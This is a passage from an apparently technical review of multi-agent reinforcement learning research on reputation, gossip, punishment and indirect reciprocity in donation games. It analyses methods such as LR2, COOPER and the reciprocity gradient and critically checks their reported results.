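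Direct punishment took longer to produce cooperation than third-party punishment. For roughly the first 140 episodes, agents using direct punishment fined cooperators as well as defectors, so they had no reason to cooperate, and cooperation rose sharply only around episode 350. Third-party punishment was better targeted early on and led to more cooperation in the end. Combining the two produced the fastest rise and the highest level of cooperation. Results were similar in populations of up to 30 agents.

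The populations ranked differently by total reward. With the larger payment, fining a defector reduces the group's total reward by 1, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. Fining a cooperator reduces it by 13. Agents under third-party punishment never stopped fining cooperators entirely, and those with both kinds of punishment had twice as many opportunities to do so. Direct punishment with partner choice had the highest total reward by the end, despite a lower rate of cooperation, because its agents had almost stopped punishing. These totals include the payments for fining defectors. If a designer had to fund those payments, each fine on a defector would also be a loss of 13.

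### Choosing partners by reputation

Partner choice avoids the main weakness of image scoring, which is that refusing to help a defector lowers an agent's own score. Agents that choose their partners can avoid defectors without having to refuse them. A good reputation brings more games or better partners, so it is worth having even without punishment.

Partner choice can produce cooperation even when an agent's reputation is only its last action. Deep Q-learners learned to cooperate this way in earlier work by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, which Dasgupta and Musolesi describe. Dasgupta and Musolesi used a lifetime score instead, arguing that it is harder to build and therefore more trustworthy. In their populations with the smaller reward for punishing, partner choice was not enough to produce cooperation. The type of score may be part of the reason. If partners look only at the last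 action, one defection can lose an agent its next partner. After a few hundred rounds of cooperation, one defection barely changes a lifetime score, so the agent risks little by defecting. This explanation is untested, because the two studies differ in other respects and Dasgupta and Musolesi did not run partner choice without punishment.

Their agents did learn to use the scores. With the larger payment, they nearly always chose cooperators, whichever kind of punishment was available. Partner choice increased cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed out cycles in which defection and fines rose and fell together. Under third-party punishment, it slightly slowed the rise of cooperation.

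The title of Ren and Zeng's 2023 article, *Reputation-based interaction promotes cooperation with reinforcement learning*, states a similar conclusion. They continue this work in their 2024 paper, *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by asking how agents on a network come to select their neighbours. Earlier researchers had attributed cooperation on networks to spatial interaction that brings agents with similar strategies together. Ren and Zeng ask how learners produce this grouping themselves.

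Under partner choice, the value of a good reputation depends on which agents can refuse to play. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation, every agent can pick any other, and the chosen agent must play. A defector can therefore choose the most reputable cooperator and exploit it for ten rounds. Being popular brings a cooperator more games, but some are with partners it would have turned down. If agents could decline, defectors would find fewer cooperators to play with, and a bad reputation would harm them more.

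## Agents that learn to judge as well as to act

In the experiments so far, the designers decided how agents earn good and bad labels. Learning to judge is harder than learning to act, because a judgement brings no immediate reward. Suppose that, in a group of ten, agent J labels a defector bad. Others may then refuse to help the defector, which may eventually learn to help good partners. J gains only if it later becomes one of those partners, and by then it has made many other judgements that might equally have caused the gain.

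The labels also have no meaning at first. Each agent has to settle on one of 16 second-order norms and one of 16 action rules, which makes 256 combinations. Whether a combination benefits the agent depends on which ones the other agents have settled on. If each agent keeps its own opinions of the others, two agents can disagree about a third even when they judge by the same norm.

### How private opinions drift apart

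Suppose observers X and Y both use stern judging and start with a good opinion of everyone. Y makes one mistake:

1. A helps B. X sees this correctly and still thinks A is good. Y mistakes the help for a refusal and decides A is bad.
2. C, who thinks A is good, helps A. X thinks C is good. Y thinks C has helped a bad agent, so it decides C is bad.
3. D helps C. X thinks D is good, and Y decides D is bad.

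All three donors were generous, but Y now has a bad opinion of each of them. When Y refuses to help one of them, X will decide that Y is bad.

We can calculate how quickly such disagreements build up. Suppose every observer sees every donation or refusal and misreads 5% of them. Two observers then see the same act differently 9.5% of the time. Under stern judging, they disagree about the donor if they saw the act differently or if they already disagreed about the recipient, but not if both are true. If δ is the share of agents they disagree about, then after everyone has acted once more it becomes

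0.905δ + 0.095(1 − δ)

If the observers start in full agreement, δ rises to 9.5% after one round, 17% after two and 23% after three, and reaches about 44% after ten. It settles at 50%, where the observers agree only as often as they would by chance. Under image scoring it stays at 9.5%, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation and each new act replaces the old opinion.

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight under these conditions in simulated populations of 90. Each population had 30 players using one of the eight pairs, 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 unconditional defectors. Players observed 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those. After two million interactions, players using stern judging had effectively random opinions of everyone, and players using the Judging norm (L8)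 thought everyone was bad.

Players using four of the eight pairs, L3 to L6, also judged defectors too favorably, thinking well of between 31% and 50% of them. Under the norms in these pairs, a bad agent earns approval for refusing to help another bad agent, so defectors could gain good opinions by refusing to help each other.

Hilbe and colleagues then let players imitate more successful players, with b = 5 and c = 1. Populations that could choose between consistent standing (L2), unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection used consistent standing 89% of the time. The figures were 30% for L1, 24% for L7, and below 1% for each of L3 to L6, which include simple standing and stern judging. Even when consistent standing was common, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

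Finer scores are one possible remedy, and gossip is another. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces good-or-bad judgments with more nuanced opinions. In the model used in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), disagreement is greatest before any gossip and disappears if agents gossip without limit, because their private opinions merge into a single public one.

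### Q-learners that label one another

In 2021, Anastassacos and colleagues gave their Q-learners the task of judging. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent looks at each player's action and their partner's label, then gives each player a new label. The agents use larger Q-tables that cover both judging and acting, but they still receive rewards only for the games they play.

The new label appears to replace the player's old one for the whole group, so the agents do not build up the private disagreements that Hilbe and colleagues studied. The agents can still judge differently, so a player's label depends on which one happens to judge it.

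Without help, the learners quickly settled on unconditional defection. Seeded discriminators helped much less than under an imposed norm, where a 20% share was enough. Here, even when half the population were seeds, the learners cooperated with each other only 30% of the time. Introspection, the added reward for how an agent would treat a copy of itself, worked better than seeding but left the learners uncoordinated. Combining 50% seeds with introspection at α = 0.6 raised cooperation to 80%.

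In the combined experiment, the learners settled on image scoring and the discriminator about 75% of the time. This seems surprising because image scoring gives an agent no reason to refuse bad partners.

### Why learners might choose image scoring

Image scoring has an advantage while labels are still close to random. Suppose one agent tries to help everyone, another tries to help no one, and each does the opposite 5% of the time. Image scoring gives the helper a good label 95% of the time and the defector a good label 5% of the time. Stern judging gives both agents good labels half the time if half of all partners have good labels. Image scoring therefore produces informative labels immediately, whereas stern judging does so only after agents begin to act on labels.

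Image scoring also works better than stern judging when judges disagree about the norm, because the judge considers only the act it has just seen. Stern judging also relies on the recipient's label, which came from an earlier judge who may have used a different rule.

These advantages may explain how learners arrive at image scoring, but they do not make it stable. Suppose five of ten agents are seeds. Then at least five of a learner's nine possible partners discriminate, so at b = 5 and γ = 0.99 a good label is worth at least 2.75. Helping a bad partner lowers the learner's payoff by 1 but protects that label, so a learner that can see both labels gains at least 1.75 by helping. If judges used image scoring only three-quarters of the time and otherwise ignored the act, the learner would still gain at least 1.06.

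Anastassacos and colleagues describe image scoring with the discriminator strategy as a stable equilibrium, but with these numbers a learner would do better by helping everyone. Introspection doesn't change this, because an unconditional helper would cooperate with its copy even if it had a bad label, while a discriminator would not.

The seeds can limit defection anyway, because they keep refusing bad partners even when this lowers their own payoff. But this does not explain why the learners themselves refused bad partners. The learners may not have finished learning. Removing the seeds once cooperation is established and letting the learners continue would test this. If image scoring is as fragile as the calculation suggests, cooperation should then break down.

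### Giving the judge its own reward

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing reward directly. Its method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent two neural networks, each with two layers of 32 units. The agent uses one, the "dilemma policy", to decide whether to cooperate, and the other, the "evaluation policy", to score each neighbour from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the scores its neighbours give it.

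In the main experiments, 400 agents occupy a square grid, and each takes one action at a time towards all four of its neighbours. Reputation changes what the agent learns from. If P is its reputation, its reward is

[β + (1 − β)P] × game payoff

With β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps its whole payoff and an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps half.

The evaluation policy has a different reward, which compares the judge's payoff from one neighbour with its average payoff across all its neighbours. Suppose a cooperating judge gets 1 from each of three cooperators and −0.3 from a defector. Its average is 0.675, so each cooperator is 0.325 above average and the defector is 0.975 below. The printed formula adds these four differences, which always gives zero, so in practice the method presumably treats each neighbour separately. The reward also includes a penalty, weighted by μ, for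 disagreeing with other agents' scores for the same neighbour.

A score cannot affect a neighbour's behaviour until the neighbour has learned from it. Ren and colleagues therefore update the dilemma policies first, let the agents play again, and use the new results to train the evaluation policies. They train the agents for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and repeat each experiment five times.

They compared LR2 with agents that see only their neighbours' past actions, and with agents that learn to score each other but whose rewards do not depend on the scores. The payoffs in the table are equivalent to those of a donation game.

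| Agents | Cooperation at b = 1.1, c = 0.1 | Cooperation at b = 1.3, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Scores seen, rewards not scaled | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When helpers gave up very little, seeing the scores was enough for agents to reach 95% cooperation. When recipients gained a little over four times what helpers gave up, agents cooperated only if the scores also scaled their rewards.

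### How much of LR2's cooperation is reputational

Scaling can make cooperation worthwhile even if nobody treats a disreputable agent differently. Without scaling, at b = 1.3 and c = 0.3, an agent with k cooperating neighbours earns 1.3k − 1.2 by cooperating and 1.3k by defecting, so defecting is always better. With scaling, if cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, a defector keeps only β × 1.3k. Cooperating is then better with at least two cooperating neighbours at β = 0.5, three at β = 0.6 and four at β = 0.7.

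The experiments show the same pattern. With a payoff of 1.30 for defecting against a cooperator, Ren and colleagues report cooperation of 0.98 at β = 0.5, 0.82 at β = 0.6 and 0.15 at β = 0.7. The learned scores were close to those assumed in the calculation. Defectors had reputations below 0.1, and cooperators averaged about 0.75 even when the temptation to defect was strongest.

LR2 agents therefore learn to identify defectors, and the reward formula then reduces what defectors earn. The designer sets this penalty, and agents that are not subject to it undermine cooperation. At β = 0.6, cooperation fell from 0.82 to 0.35 when 10% of the agents put game payoffs ahead of reputation, and to zero when 30% did.

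Clusters of cooperators helped cooperation survive on the grid. Cooperation declined at first, while the scores were still uninformative, but some clusters survived and grew once agents could recognise defectors. Cooperation also reached 0.99 in a population with random pairs, so clusters were not essential. Cooperation collapsed when each agent faced eight opponents per round, whether they were grid neighbours or random partners.

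In an appendix, Ren and colleagues replaced the learned judgements with fixed norms. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

| Judging rule | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2, β = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LR2, β = 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
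| Shunning | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed norms. They do not give the value of β for the fixed norms, but the appendix's other tables use the results for β = 0.6. If the fixed norms also ran at that setting, image scoring nearly matched LR2, and simple standing did better at the two highest values of T. The agents would then have learned something close to image scoring, which the researchers could have given them from the start.

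Stern judging probably fails here because an agent with both good and bad neighbours has no single action that is right towards all of them.

Some agreement between judges helped cooperation, which was highest at μ = 0.2 in every case tested. When T was 1.37, cooperation was lowest at μ = 1, where agreeing with other judges mattered as much to a judge as its own reward.

### Whether scaling punishes agents with good reputations

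Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that LR2's reward has a design flaw. If an agent cooperates and its partner defects, the agent's payoff is negative, and a better reputation makes the scaled loss larger.

The arithmetic supports Song and colleagues at the values they used to compare the methods (b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and β = 0.5). An agent that helps and gets nothing back loses 0.10 if its reputation is 1 and 0.05 if its reputation is 0. However, 0.10 is just the ordinary cost of helping, so scaling never increases the loss and only reduces it for agents with worse reputations.

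Over a longer period, reputation also scales what the agent gains. If a share p of partners cooperate, an agent that always cooperates and has a reputation of 1 earns 0.5p − 0.1 per round. An agent that always defects and has a reputation of 0 earns 0.25p. Cooperating earns more when p is above 40%. At p = 10%, the cooperator loses 0.05 and the defector gains 0.025, while at p = 80% the cooperator gains 0.3 and the defector gains 0.2. The criticism therefore matters most early in training, when cooperation is rare.

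Ren and colleagues' own results suggest that agents can get past this stage, since cooperators earned less than defectors at first but more later. In the harder game, cooperation was 0.98 with scaling and zero without it, so scaling helped more than it hurt.

LR2 still did worse than the new method in Song and colleagues' comparison. Their version of LR2 uses reputations from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so an agent with the worst reputation has its payoff multiplied by zero. It then gets the same reward whether it helps or refuses, which leaves it little to learn from. Their population also had 10 agents instead of 400. Either difference could have affected the result, so the comparison does not show that the incentive they criticise caused it.

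### Learning opinions and actions together

Song and colleagues call their own method COOPER, for "COOPeration with Emergent Reputation". Each agent has a private opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and shares its opinions with its neighbours on a fixed social network. Its game partners come from the whole population at random. In each round, a COOPER agent goes through three steps:

1. The gossip module, a neural network, combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours.
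2. The policy uses the resulting opinions to choose an action.
3. The interaction module, another network, revises the agent's opinion of its partner. Its inputs are the current opinion and what both players did in their last two encounters with each other, including the one just finished.

During training, the interaction module comes before the policy, so the policy receives the opinion held after the encounter. The training signal passes back through the policy into both opinion modules. If an action turned out well, the update adjusts both the opinions and the policy to make that action more likely. Judgements are therefore trained as part of the decisions they inform and need no separate reward.

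An ordinary policy gradient uses the information the agent had when it acted, whereas in COOPER's update the policy's input already reflects the action being evaluated. Song and colleagues argue that the most recent encounter is the most relevant one to learn from, but the usual mathematical justification for policy gradients does not automatically apply to this update.

COOPER minimises a loss with three parts:

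L = L_env + λ_conf L_conf + λ_ent L_ent

L_env is the actor–critic term, based on the game's rewards. L_conf is the squared distance between the agent's opinions after gossip and the average opinion of its neighbours. L_ent encourages exploration.

Song and colleagues say COOPER learns entirely from the game's rewards, but the conformity term L_conf adds an incentive to agree with others. They set its weight to 0.5 when a single COOPER agent had to adapt to agents with fixed rules, and to 0 in self-play, where every agent uses COOPER. Any agreement in self-play must therefore come from gossip and learning.

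### One COOPER agent among agents with fixed rules

In the adaptation experiments, one COOPER agent joins nine agents that follow fixed rules. The fixed agents raise their opinion of a partner by 0.25 when it cooperates, lower it by 0.25 when it defects, and pass these changes on to their neighbours. All results are averages over six runs with different random seeds.

In one experiment, the nine agents defect by default but cooperate with anyone whose reputation is above 0.5. On their own, they all end up defecting. The COOPER agent learned to keep cooperating until its reputation with them was high enough for them to cooperate in return. Without gossip, an agent would have to help a single partner three times to build its reputation with that partner, at a total cost of 0.9 when c = 0.3. Gossip lets one act of help influence several future partners.

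The COOPER agent also passed on better opinions of the agents that had cooperated with it. When it was well connected in the network, those opinions helped the other nine agents cooperate with each other. It therefore worked much like a seeded agent, except that it had learned its behaviour.

In another experiment, the fixed agents copied their partner's last action unless they had a low opinion of the partner. The COOPER agent again learned to cooperate. In a mixed group, it learned to hold different opinions of the three types of agent and cooperated slightly less with those that helped unconditionally.

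Song and colleagues describe this as adapting to various existing norms, but all the fixed agents that use reputations update them in the same way, by what amounts to image scoring with a running score. They differ only in their action rules and thresholds. The experiments show that a COOPER agent can adapt to different ways of using a score, but not that it could learn what earns a good reputation under a norm such as stern judging. The conformity term also rewards the agent for copying its neighbours' opinions, so its accurate opinions may come partly from imitation.

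### What COOPER agents learn from each other

In self-play, all ten agents started with neutral opinions and no common norm. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, they reached 72.6% cooperation on a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few. Cooperation was lower on networks where connections were spread more evenly, and lowest when every agent was connected to every other. Agents that received the same observations but had no opinion modules ended up defecting.

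The result was sensitive to the starting conditions and the size of the group:

| Scale-free network | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all opinions start at 0 | 0.726 |
| 10 agents, all opinions start at 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 agents, all opinions start at −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 agents, random starting opinions | 0.48 |
| 10 agents that can misreport their opinions | 0.47 |
| 30 agents | 0.398 |
| 60 agents | 0.336 |

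Song and colleagues suggest that larger groups cooperate less because gossip takes longer to spread. Opinions have to travel about 1.6 links on average among 10 agents and about 3 among 60. But fully connected groups, where gossip travels fastest, cooperated least, so distance cannot be the whole explanation. The larger groups may also have needed more training. Their episodes were longer but the total number of steps was the same, so they completed only 200 episodes with 30 agents and 100 with 60, compared with 600 with 10.

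The fully connected agents learned a rule unlike any of the norms from theory. In Song and colleagues' simplified version, an agent helps a partner if its opinion of that partner is above −0.3 and refuses if it is below −0.6. In their worked example, the agent's opinion of the partner falls by 1 when the agent itself helps and rises by 1 when it refuses.

The opinion therefore records what the agent last did for its partner and contains no judgement of the partner's conduct. Two agents that start with neutral opinions help each other, then refuse each other, then help again. They cooperate half the time and earn 0.1 per round on average, compared with 0.2 if they always cooperated.

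Song and colleagues claim this policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can earn more by changing its own behaviour alone. They support this by letting one partner refuse once and then return to the rule. The table also includes a partner that always refuses.

| Partner's payoff | Follows the rule | Refuses once, then returns to the rule | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
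| Round 2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

After two rounds, the opinions return to zero and the sequence repeats. A partner that always refuses earns two and a half times as much as one that follows the rule, because the agent keeps helping it every other round. The rule as printed is therefore not an equilibrium. If the opinion depended on the partner's act instead, so that a refusal improved the partner's reputation, the defector would do even better. The example leaves out gossip and the agent's view of its own reputation, which also affect the full policy and might reduce this advantage.

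On scale-free networks, agents with many connections learned a similar pattern. Agents with few connections always helped unless both players had helped in their last encounter, in which case they helped only some of the time. They too would keep helping a partner that never helped them.

### Separating gossip from direct experience

Song and colleagues removed each opinion module in turn. Removing the gossip module substantially reduced cooperation on the scale-free network but did not eliminate it, whereas the agents never learned to cooperate without the interaction module.

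The agents that could not gossip knew about a partner only from their own encounters with it. If their reputation-like opinions sustained any cooperation, it was therefore direct reciprocity, or at least a response to shared history. They had plenty of opportunity for it, since each agent plays in all 50 rounds of an episode and meets each of its nine possible partners five or six times.

The interaction module is the only way an agent's conduct can affect anyone's opinion of it. Without that module, agents can still exchange opinions, but those opinions contain no information about what anyone has done, so gossip spreads nothing useful, even if it might work well with the module present. The other result therefore doesn't show that gossip matters little.

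The evidence that a norm emerged is also ambiguous. Song and colleagues compare agents' norms by plotting how likely an agent is to help a partner after each possible outcome of its last two encounters with that partner. The plots show how an agent responds to its own history with a partner, but not how it treats a stranger that has helped or refused to help someone else.

Lin and colleagues' condition, in which each pair meets only once per episode, would separate the effect of gossip from that of repeated encounters. An agent could still form an opinion of its partner, but that opinion could affect later games only by reaching other agents through gossip. If COOPER agents still cooperated more than agents without the gossip module, the difference would have to come from what they learned about strangers from others.

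## Crediting an action for its effect on other agents' judgements

COOPER trains an agent's own opinions together with its actions, but the agent can learn how its actions change other agents' opinions only from the rewards that eventually follow. Lin and colleagues address this part of the problem. After a donation, the recipient sends out a signal about the donor, which changes the donor's reputation. The donation brings the donor a reward only if a stranger later reads that reputation and gives the donor more.

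The stranger's own reputation can also rise because it gave more, so other agents treat it better, and some of them later meet the original donor. Lin and colleagues call the task of accounting for all these routes the influence attribution problem. Their method, the reciprocity gradient, calculates an action's effect step by step along these routes instead of estimating it from the rewards that follow.

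### A case with linear opponents

Lin and colleagues use a donation game in which the donor chooses an amount a between 0 and 1. The donor loses ca and the recipient gains ba. The recipient then publishes a signal about the donor, also between 0 and 1. An agent's public score is an average of all the signals about it.

Suppose the learner A donates an amount x to C, and B later donates to A. B did not see the first donation, but it reads A's score. If the other agents respond linearly, three numbers describe the chain:

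- C's signal about A rises by 0.8 for each unit that A donates.
- The new signal has a weight of 0.5 in A's score.
- B's donation rises by 0.9 for each unit of A's score.

Multiplying these gives 0.36, so each unit that A donates to C raises B's later donation by 0.36. Ignoring the discount factor, with b = 10 and c = 1, the derivative of A's total reward R is

dR/dx = 0.36b − c = 3.6 − 1 = 2.6

This is the future benefit minus the present cost. It is positive, so A should donate more. At b = 2 it is −0.28, so A should donate less. The 0.36 has the same role as q in the earlier condition γqb > c, because it measures how strongly later help depends on what the agent does now.

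A method that learns from sampled rewards has to separate the 3.6 from everything else that affects the agent's reward. Suppose A is the donor half the time, always donates about 1, and gets 10 from half of its partners and nothing from the rest. Its total reward over ten interactions then has a standard deviation of about 15, mostly because of which partners it happens to meet. If A varies its donations by about 0.1 to learn their effect, it needs roughly 3,000 donations before the random error in its estimate is as small as the effect. By contrast, A observes its loss of 1 per unit exactly in every donation.

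An estimate of the value of donating that includes the cost but misses most of the benefit favours never donating. Learning to discriminate is even harder because the agent needs separate estimates for partners with high and low scores, each based on fewer donations.

### The chain rule across three agents

Real opponents do not respond linearly, but the same multiplication works with the slope of each response at its current value. Each of Lin and colleagues' agents has an action network, which reads the partner's score and outputs a donation, and a gossip network, which reads a donation and outputs a signal. Their smallest example has three agents with untrained networks, b = 2, c = 1, and scores that start at 0.5 and then equal the latest signal:

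1. A donates 0.503 to C, and C's signal about A is 0.393.
2. B reads A's score and donates 0.559 to A, which is worth 1.118 to A. A's signal about B is 0.466.
3. A reads B's score and donates 0.500 to B.

A's total reward is −0.503 + 1.118 − 0.500 = 0.115. A small change to a parameter θ in A's action network changes both of its donations directly. It also changes what B gives in step 2, and the chain rule puts the value of that change at

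b × (change in B's donation per unit of A's score) × (change in A's score per unit of C's signal) × (change in C's signal per unit of A's donation) × (change in A's donation per unit of θ)

The chain then continues into step 3, because B's donation affects A's signal about B, and that signal affects what A gives B.

Standard software for training neural networks can add up the effects along all these routes in a single backward pass, provided it keeps the whole episode as one connected calculation. Lin and colleagues checked this by changing one parameter slightly and replaying the episode. The backward pass gave a slope of 0.01003 and the replay gave 0.01013.

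For longer episodes, they write the influence of agent i's score on agent j's score as a recursion:

ds_j/ds_i = ∂s_j/∂s_i + Σ_k (∂s_j/∂s_k)(ds_k/ds_i)

The first term is the direct link. Agent j donates more to i when i has a higher score, and i's signal then raises j's score. The sum covers every route that passes through a third agent k. With the slopes from the linear case, a direct link has a strength of 0.36, a route with two links 0.13 and a route with three links about 0.05. Each long route is therefore weak, but the number of long routes grows quickly with the population.

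If the norm also takes reputations into account, the recursion stays the same and each direct link gains extra terms. The norm does have to be smooth, however, and a norm with two labels has no slopes. Lin and colleagues replace stern judging with

signal = ½ [1 + tanh(5(a − ½)) × tanh(5(s − ½))]

where a is the donation and s is the recipient's score. When s is 0.9, donating everything earns a signal of about 0.98 and donating nothing earns about 0.02. When s is 0.1, these values are reversed. When s is exactly 0.5, every donation earns 0.5, so the slope is zero and the method gets no guidance about what to give that partner.

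### Fitting models of the other agents

The learner doesn't know the other agents' functions, so it fits its own neural networks to their public donations and signals. Training then repeats three stages:

1. The learner plays real episodes and records what everyone does.
2. It adjusts its models to predict the other agents' donations and signals.
3. It freezes the models, replays the same sequence of meetings with the models in place of the other agents, and uses the gradient to improve its own two networks.

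Replaying the meetings introduces no bias, because the game pairs agents at random whatever they do. In the main experiment, the learner goes through these stages 200 times and updates its networks 50 times on each pass.

The models are reliable only where the learner has data. Against stern judging, the learner soon made mostly generous donations to high-scoring partners, so it had little data on other situations. Only one run in three learned to discriminate. Lin and colleagues then had the learner donate random amounts for 100 episodes before training, fitted the models to those episodes and then kept them fixed. Together with noisier donations and longer training, this raised the success rate to seven runs in ten. Keeping the models fixed is safe only because the opponents never change.

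Even then, the learner's expected payoff in its simulated games was about 1.0 higher per interaction than its payoff in the real ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to small prediction errors that build up over about 50 interactions. The results below come from the real games.

### Results against fixed opponents

One learner plays with two opponents that follow fixed rules, usually with b = 10 and c = 1. Lin and colleagues compare the learner's payoff with a full-cooperation reference, which is (b − c)/2 = 4.5 per interaction if both opponents cooperate. If one opponent always defects, the reference is 2.25, which assumes that the learner and the cooperator always help each other and the learner never helps the defector.

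Opponents that use simple standing are an easy case because donating everything to everyone is close to the best response. The learner did this and reached 91% of the reference. Stern judging can require the learner to discriminate. When scores started at random and the learner had access to the opponents' true functions, it learned in all five runs to give to partners with high scores and refuse those with low ones, and it earned 72% of the reference. With fitted models, the seven successful runs averaged 94% of that payoff.

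Lin and colleagues had to design new opponents for the learner's gossip to affect the donations it receives. If the other agents base their donations only on their partner's score, the learner's signals about them have little effect on what they give it. A "proud cooperator" instead gives more when its own score is high, so the learner can encourage it to give by praising it. A "hybrid cooperator" uses the average of its own score and its partner's, giving 98% of the maximum when the average is 0.9, 73% at 0.6 and 50% at 0.5.

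The hardest task pairs the learner with a hybrid cooperator and an unconditional defector. The learner has to earn a high score for itself and keep the cooperator's score high. It also has to give the defector bad signals, because the learner's action network takes only scores as input and could not otherwise recognise the defector. With fitted models, the learner earned 2.225, or 99% of the reference, and both networks learned to discriminate in all 20 runs.

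Lin and colleagues compared the method with DPG, DDPG and TD3, three actor–critic methods for continuous actions. DDPG extends DPG with a store of past experience and slowly changing copies of the networks, and TD3 adds a second critic to limit overestimates. The table shows payoffs as a share of the reference.

| What the learner trains | Opponents | Reciprocity gradient | DPG | DDPG | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
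| Donations | two that use stern judging, mostly good scores at the start | 87% | 49% | 46% | 47% |
| Gossip (c = 5) | proud cooperator and defector | 96% | 61% | 53% | 59% |
| Both | hybrid cooperator and defector | 99% | 80% | 69% | 69% |

In the last task, none of the three other methods learned to discriminate in any of its ten runs. Training TD3 for longer left it at 70%.

Lin and colleagues also tested Ren and colleagues' LR2, in which an agent's reputation affects its reward, and it also settled on one constant donation. They used the default in LR2's published code, which adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff instead of multiplying the payoff by a term based on reputation. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the multiplicative version.

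The learner exceeded the reference when it trained both networks against a proud cooperator and a defector, earning 104% of it with a constant donation. Lin and colleagues describe this as unconditional cooperation, but an agent that gave everything to both opponents could earn at most 2.0, or 89% of the reference. More likely, the learner gave very little and praised the proud cooperator, which ignores its partner's score.

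### Whether sampling explains the failures

Lin and colleagues conclude that the other methods fail because they have no analytic path through the opponents' responses. But the critics' limited input may also have contributed to the failures. As Lin and colleagues describe the setup, each critic receives the same input as the network it trains, so the action network's critic receives the recipient's score but not the learner's own.

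Like a Q-learner that observes only its partner's label, such a critic cannot connect a donation to better treatment later, so it rates giving nothing as best no matter how much data it has. The reciprocity gradient avoids this problem because it follows the learner's score through the whole episode, even though that score is not an input to the action network.

The reports of what the baselines learned do not settle the question. Lin and colleagues write in the main text that TD3 and LR2 ended up giving almost nothing in the joint task, but in the appendix that the three actor–critic methods ended up giving almost everything. The payoffs are consistent with either account.

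Sampled rewards can be enough in simpler games. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners, which saw both labels, learned the leading eight's action rules from such rewards. A fairer comparison would give the critics the learner's own score, or use a policy-gradient method that sums rewards over the whole episode without a critic. Either change would let the baselines credit a donation for later help, though the estimates would still be noisy.

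### When partners never meet twice

In the experiments so far, the same two agents could meet several times in an episode, so direct reciprocity may have contributed to the results. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiments with each agent donating to every other agent exactly once, which makes six interactions with three agents.

The payoff for training donations against stern judging was 73% of the reference under both schedules. Against simple standing, it fell from 91% to 70%. Reputation alone can therefore support learning to donate, although the shorter episodes also gave the learner less data per episode to fit its models. The best of the three actor–critic methods reached about 30% against stern judging. Lin and colleagues put the payoff for always refusing at 56%, so all three methods did worse than the better constant action.

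In the joint task, the payoff fell from 99% to 79%. The gossip network produced the same signal for every donation in all seven runs, while the action network still discriminated in six. Lin and colleagues found that the gradient that trains the gossip network was a fifth as large as before. It had already been about 4% as large as the action network's, which is why they gave the gossip network a learning rate 100 times higher. They attribute the collapse to the loss of repeated meetings.

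The order of events suggests that the learner had little to gain from learning to gossip. A recipient publishes its signal after the donation, and the hybrid cooperator donates to the learner only once, so praising it comes too late to make it give the learner more. The defector never changes its behaviour. Gossip can still help the learner decide whether to donate to these two agents, but a wrong decision lowers its payoff by at most 1. Lin and colleagues note that, in the version that trains gossip alone, a nearly constant signal is close to the best response under this schedule.

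The short episodes may also partly explain the fall to 79%. Scores start at random values, so the cooperator initially gives about half the maximum on average, and six interactions leave little time for that amount to rise.

A group with several hybrid cooperators would better test whether agents can learn indirect gossip. If the learner praised one cooperator, a second would give that cooperator more, gain a better score in return and later give more to the learner. This could work even if no agent donated to the same partner twice.

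### From 5 to 30 agents

Lin and colleagues ran populations of up to 30 agents, again allowing repeated meetings. The learner used one shared model of the other agents, with a short code identifying each, so the model did not grow with the population. In the joint task, about half of the other agents were hybrid cooperators and the rest were defectors. Because the exact share varied with rounding, the table compares each payoff with the payoff from full cooperation for the actual mix.

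| Agents, including the learner | Hybrid cooperators among the others | Learner's payoff | Full-cooperation payoff for this mix | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 96% |
| 10 | 4 of 9 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 95% |
| 15 | 7 of 14 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 97% |
| 20 | 10 of 19 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 98% |
| 25 | 12 of 24 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 97% |
| 30 | 14 of 29 | 2.12 | 2.17 | 98% |

All six payoffs are higher than an agent could earn by giving everything to everyone, which is at most 1.91 with 30 agents. However, they are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues report the best point in each run instead of the last.

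Against stern judging, the learner reached 93% to 95% of the reference at every size, a higher share than with three agents. Almost every agent in these larger groups had a good score, so the learner did well by giving to everyone. These runs therefore do not test whether it can learn to discriminate in a large group.

Gossip became less effective as the population grew. With 30 agents, the learner was only one of 29 recipients whose signals determined a proud cooperator's score. In the gossip-only task with c = 5, where about half of the other agents were proud cooperators, the payoff fell from 1.20 with three agents to between 0.58 and 0.96 in the larger groups.

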